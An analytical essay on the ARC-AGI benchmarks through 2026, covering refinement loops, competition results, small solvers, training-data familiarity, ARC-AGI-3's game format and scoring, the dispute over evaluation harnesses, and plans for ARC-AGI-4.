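Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. Google's Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power to reason for longer, reached 45% at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). An explicit check against the examples therefore helped more than longer reasoning, at least on these puzzles and with these models. This is some of the better evidence for Chollet's view that neural networks benefit from being combined with a component that handles exact structure.

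The advantage had disappeared six months later, when Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%. ARC Prize (2025) had expected companies to build such loops into their own systems. If they did, the later scores support the method, but if better training was enough by itself, the outer loop was only a temporary aid.

The Foundation uses "refinement loop" much more broadly than this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the term also covers test-time training, which refines the network's parameters, and self-correcting chains of thought. ARC Prize wrote in a post on the same results that "refinement is intelligence". Like "program synthesis" before it, the term is too broad to explain why one successful system did better than another.

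### The 2026 competition

The Foundation made 2026 the last year for ARC-AGI-2 as an official competition and promised the Grand Prize to the top score, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026). Each entry had 12 hours to solve 240 tasks on four modest graphics chips without internet access. This allowed three minutes per task, close to the human testers' average time.

On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and that all the winning solutions are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's win the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

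This result matters more for Chollet's argument than GPT-6.2's slightly higher score. In December 2025 the Foundation said that engineering had become the main obstacle to accuracy in this format, while efficiency still needed new science. Within a year the best offline accuracy nearly quadrupled on the same kind of hardware.

In their report on a lower-scoring entry, Nguyen and Trinh describe how they raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, from 26.81% to 44.03% on the semi-private set. Most of the gain came from how they ran the model. They capped its thinking time, gave every puzzle one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and had the model write a Python program after each answer, which software checked against the puzzle's examples. ARC Prize had measured the same model at 42.4%, without Nguyen and Trinh's extra training or the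 12-hour limit.

Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model made up of many specialized subnetworks, or experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. They removed over 40% of the experts in each layer so that the chips had enough memory to work on more puzzles at once, and gave the model a tool for checking programs. The result seems to come mostly from the neural network, with program checking as a useful addition, and the approach doesn't look like a new theory of learning.

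The hardware limit also leaves out the vast experience that a pretrained language model gained before the run, which Chollet's definition would count.

### Small systems

Some much smaller systems give a better idea of what ARC puzzles require, because most start with little or no prior training.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than NVARC's model. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. The network updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, then uses the notes to improve the draft. It can repeat this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It never writes a human-readable program, so its results count against the idea that a solver needs explicit code, but they fit the idea that repeated correction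 helps.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It is trained to find the shortest description of that puzzle, on the principle that a short description has to capture the rule. This takes about 20 minutes on a home graphics card. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, which is within the range that Chollet and colleagues regard as noise. Still, no system here comes closer to the spirit of Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, because its experience is a few grids and its priors are whatever Liao and Gu built into the network's design. It achieves this efficiency by gradually adjusting its parameters rather than by searching through programs, the method Chollet prefers.

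In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, an LLM evolves Python programs for the puzzles and then trains on its own attempts to get better at searching. ARC Prize reports that it scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written grid operations. The method did not carry over easily to ARC-AGI-2. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes three months of work on Python-writing systems for that benchmark, including an extension of SOAR. The work ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, which suggests that writing code helps little when the model cannot infer the rule.

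AlexNot is the purest test of program synthesis because it has no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-built detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set for $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores on the private set in 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%, but developers can study only the public tasks while writing their detectors.

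Nguyen and Trinh also combined AlexNot with NVARC and got 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, compared with an average of 28.96% when they ran NVARC's released model by itself. They take this as proof that neural and symbolic methods work better together, but the 2.57-point gain is too small to prove much, because repeated runs of the same set-up varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. AlexNot's low price is more impressive, because it shows that cheap symbolic search can solve some of the tasks that ARC-AGI-2's designers meant to protect from brute force.

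Networks that treat the grids as pictures or sequences have also done well. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) trained an image model only on ARC data and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh's best run with NVARC's model, which is about fifty times larger and began as a language model, scored 34.86% on the same tasks. A model can apparently solve a third of ARC-AGI-2 without training on internet text. How efficiently the small model learned, in Chollet's sense, depends on how many practice puzzles it needed.

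### Familiarity with the format

When the ARC Prize Foundation tests a commercial model, it supplies each grid as rows of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours in the prompt. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that the target was "Green (3)" and the pattern "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

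The Foundation was worried about what it calls knowledge-dependent overfitting, in which a model that has studied many public puzzles does well on hidden ones because the two sets resemble each other. Gemini could have benefited in this way even if no hidden puzzle had leaked. The Foundation believed such overfitting was happening on both benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, but could not say how much it raised the scores. It also argued that AI reasoning works reliably only where the model already has enough knowledge of the subject and can check its answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. The claim about humans is too strong, since people also reason better about things they know.

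Familiarity with ARC puzzles can't be the whole explanation. The ARChitects had specialized in them in 2024, yet their system solved almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2. More practice puzzles don't automatically help either. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but no version of NVARC's model trained on them beat the version trained on 1,920 real tasks. Their puzzles did differ from real ones in some ways. For example, the output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. A company with more resources could produce closer imitations.

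The result on the private set is the strongest evidence against this objection. Chen's system solved those tasks offline, so a leak through a company's servers cannot explain its 91.25% score. The designers had also removed any task that seemed solvable by the same program as another, so to score that high the system had to work out rules it had not seen in that exact form.

Even the private score comes from puzzles that resemble the public ones, because the Foundation designed the sets to be alike. It matched the public, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde gives one reason for liking the benchmark as the fact that every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. The hidden puzzles combine these familiar concepts in new ways. Chollet and colleagues called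 the ability to solve such puzzles compositional generalization. By late 2026 machines could do this better than the average person in the conference room, though their developers had been able to study the format for seven years.

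## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games and gives the player no worked examples. The games come without instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so the player has to experiment to work out the goal and then achieve it.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player controls it with some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. An AI model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

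The Foundation wants the games to test exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves well enough to predict it), goal-setting and planning. The public game cd82 shows how these fit together. (The games have codes because a real name might reveal something about them.) The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. A new player presses keys and finds that one turns the container and another applies paint. After a few tries, the player may notice that the container's direction decides which side gets the paint. Nobody explains what the pattern is for, so the player has to guess that it is a target to copy. The player then has to choose when to turn the container and when to apply paint to reproduce the pattern. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and two never got past level 2.

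Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are in the semi-private set for commercial models, and 55 more are in the private set for the offline competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, whereas the Foundation had matched the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2. The Foundation also checked whether one program could solve two games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. This is a rare practical use of Chollet's idea of measuring tasks by program length.

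### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and *ARC-AGI-3* defines it for a single level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the Foundation thought too generous for such a wasteful solution. An unfinished level scores zero. (The accompanying text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but the formula as printed allows 132%.)

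Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game like cd82, the weights add up to 21, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An AI that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

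To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a slower solution would earn less than 4% for that level. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which count most.

To set a human baseline, the Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games, under much the same conditions as for ARC-AGI-2. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how the games were selected, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. The records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished 145 of 342 plays (42%) of the public games, which are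 the easier ones. Only two of the 14 people who played the game bp35 finished it.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. A lucky early choice could distort that number, so within weeks the Foundation switched to the median player. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. The two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores. The median still covers only people who completed the level, so the baseline is much better than a typical player's performance.

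RHAE counts only actions in the game. A model's thinking time before each move, internal tool calls and internal retries don't count. The leaderboard shows computing cost, but it doesn't affect the score. Pretraining is a larger omission, since Chollet's 2019 formula also accounts for the knowledge a system brings to a task, while RHAE measures only the experience gained inside one game. RHAE is still closer to his definition than a count of correct grids was.

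### From under 1% to 100%

The official scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them.

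| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

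All of these scores are on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's results page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 that shows each model's best score, so it lists Fable 5.2 below GPT-6.2. But Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, as Faisal reports.

In May, when scores were still below 1%, the Foundation reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see what was going wrong. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns. In the most common, a model noticed what an action did but didn't understand how that mattered in the game. In the game cd82, Opus had found by its fourth step that a key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

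Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took a game called ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted actions testing that theory. A model could also win a level without learning from it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real mechanic involved matching shapes and pushing. Opus needed it for the second level and never recovered.

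Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea, but then tended to go back to guessing whether the game was Tetris or Frogger.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI thought that much of this confusion came from the test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

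OpenAI reran the public games on GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it already used in its own products, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that summarizes long conversations. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would get on the same games.

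GPT-5.5 tends to start its guesses afresh, which is about what one would expect from a player who forgets their thoughts after each move. Opus's failures are harder to blame on the harness, because Opus keeps acting on wrong theories and so evidently remembers them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI's comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the harder semi-private ones. There was also some doubt about whether the official tests had treated the two companies alike, because the Foundation may have tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

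The Foundation kept the interface plain because it wanted to compare companies on equal terms and believed that a future AGI would not need outside help designed for the task. It also knew how easily a custom harness could inflate a score, and demonstrated this by releasing one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three more serious efforts with self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. The cheapest, baseline1, cost $400 and scored 99.0% by having a coding agent write a Python model of each game, check it and plan with it.

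The Foundation argues that such gains don't carry over to new games, but its main example only partly supports this. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35, and neither game was among those three.

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that any customer can use. He said that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but that this was acceptable as long as the Foundation reported the settings and costs. The Foundation now publishes both scores.

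The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test for comparing machines with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they kept their memory between key presses. The Standard harness also measures how well a model writes notes to itself. That ability is useful and reasonable to compare across models, but a low score under the Standard harness doesn't show that a model learns slowly.

GPT-6 Astra's results support this reading, since memory appears to have limited its score much more than reasoning time did. Under the Provider Adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no extended reasoning. Under the Standard harness it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low one, and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning off probably beat the low setting because a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which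 the harness keeps.

### How Astra played

Astra wrote unusually compact notes, in a shorthand it invented that was close to algebra, while earlier models described games loosely. ARC Prize quotes lines from several replays. One gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faces and that it is carrying nothing. Another lists in order which coloured arms to extend or shorten, and by how much. Notes like these probably account for part of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, because the Standard harness keeps only what a model writes down.

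In a separate trial, the Foundation let Astra run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another for combat once the guards became relevant, a third to handle moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This looks a lot like the program synthesis that Chollet recommends, although the model did it unprompted. The human testers had no such tools, and the Foundation kept the result separate from the official scores.

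With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it does, plays about as efficiently as a person. Brute-force systems still need far more actions.

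Astra costs much more per game than a human tester. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The Foundation also gives a figure of 0.067 cents per game for the electricity equivalent of the tester's brain, but it isn't sensible to compare the raw energy of a brain with the commercial price of a model.

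### Did the companies train for it?

Under the same Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in early September. One possible explanation is that the company had trained Astra on similar games. A company could do this without a leak by generating thousands of lookalikes and training on them, which the Foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. In a February post quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Chollet warned that scores would rise quickly if the big companies targeted the new benchmark "like they did for ARC-2".

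Gemini's use of ARC's colour names shows that material from the grid puzzles was in its training data, but the evidence that companies trained models specially for the games is circumstantial. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had passed 95% on the games, while no other company's model on the Foundation's list had scored much above 10%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Special training at three companies would produce such a gap, but so would games that require several abilities at once, if only the strongest models have all of them.

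Some evidence also suggests broader skill. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. And because the hidden ARC games are deliberately different from the public ones, studying the public set should help less than it did before. Targeted training remains plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened, and outsiders can't tell without knowing what the companies trained on.

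The offline competition avoids part of this problem because entrants are allowed to design for the benchmark and have to publish their work to collect a prize. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won it in December 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The same group had won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. (The games and scoring rules were different then, so the two numbers give only a rough idea of the progress.)

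By June 2026 it had switched to an open language model with 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made this system worse, and that the team credited its gains to better models and to showing the model the board as an image. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for research papers with a system that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. Their result is consistent with memory being a large part of the difficulty.

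### What Chollet expected, and what comes next

Chollet had predicted that a leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the new models would challenge views people had formed from using older ones. He presented the result as a sign of how fast AI was improving, but heavy targeting of the benchmark could also explain why it came early.

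Some readers went further, including intenex, who argued that a model and harness that together pass the best-known test of progress towards AGI must in effect be AGI. The Foundation disagrees, and says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world lacks. This is fair and follows from the Foundation's own definition of AGI. But in the spring the Foundation had published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September that data could no longer support the claim, because Astra had beaten the baseline drawn from it.

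The Foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test is about what the organizers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that need a new idea and not just known ones. The organizers think leading models can already work through formally stated open problems, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

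Invention will be harder to score than a game with a definite end. It may also be hard to reconcile with the principle that the tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Few people could be expected to come up with a new idea in a 90-minute session, unless it was a very small one.
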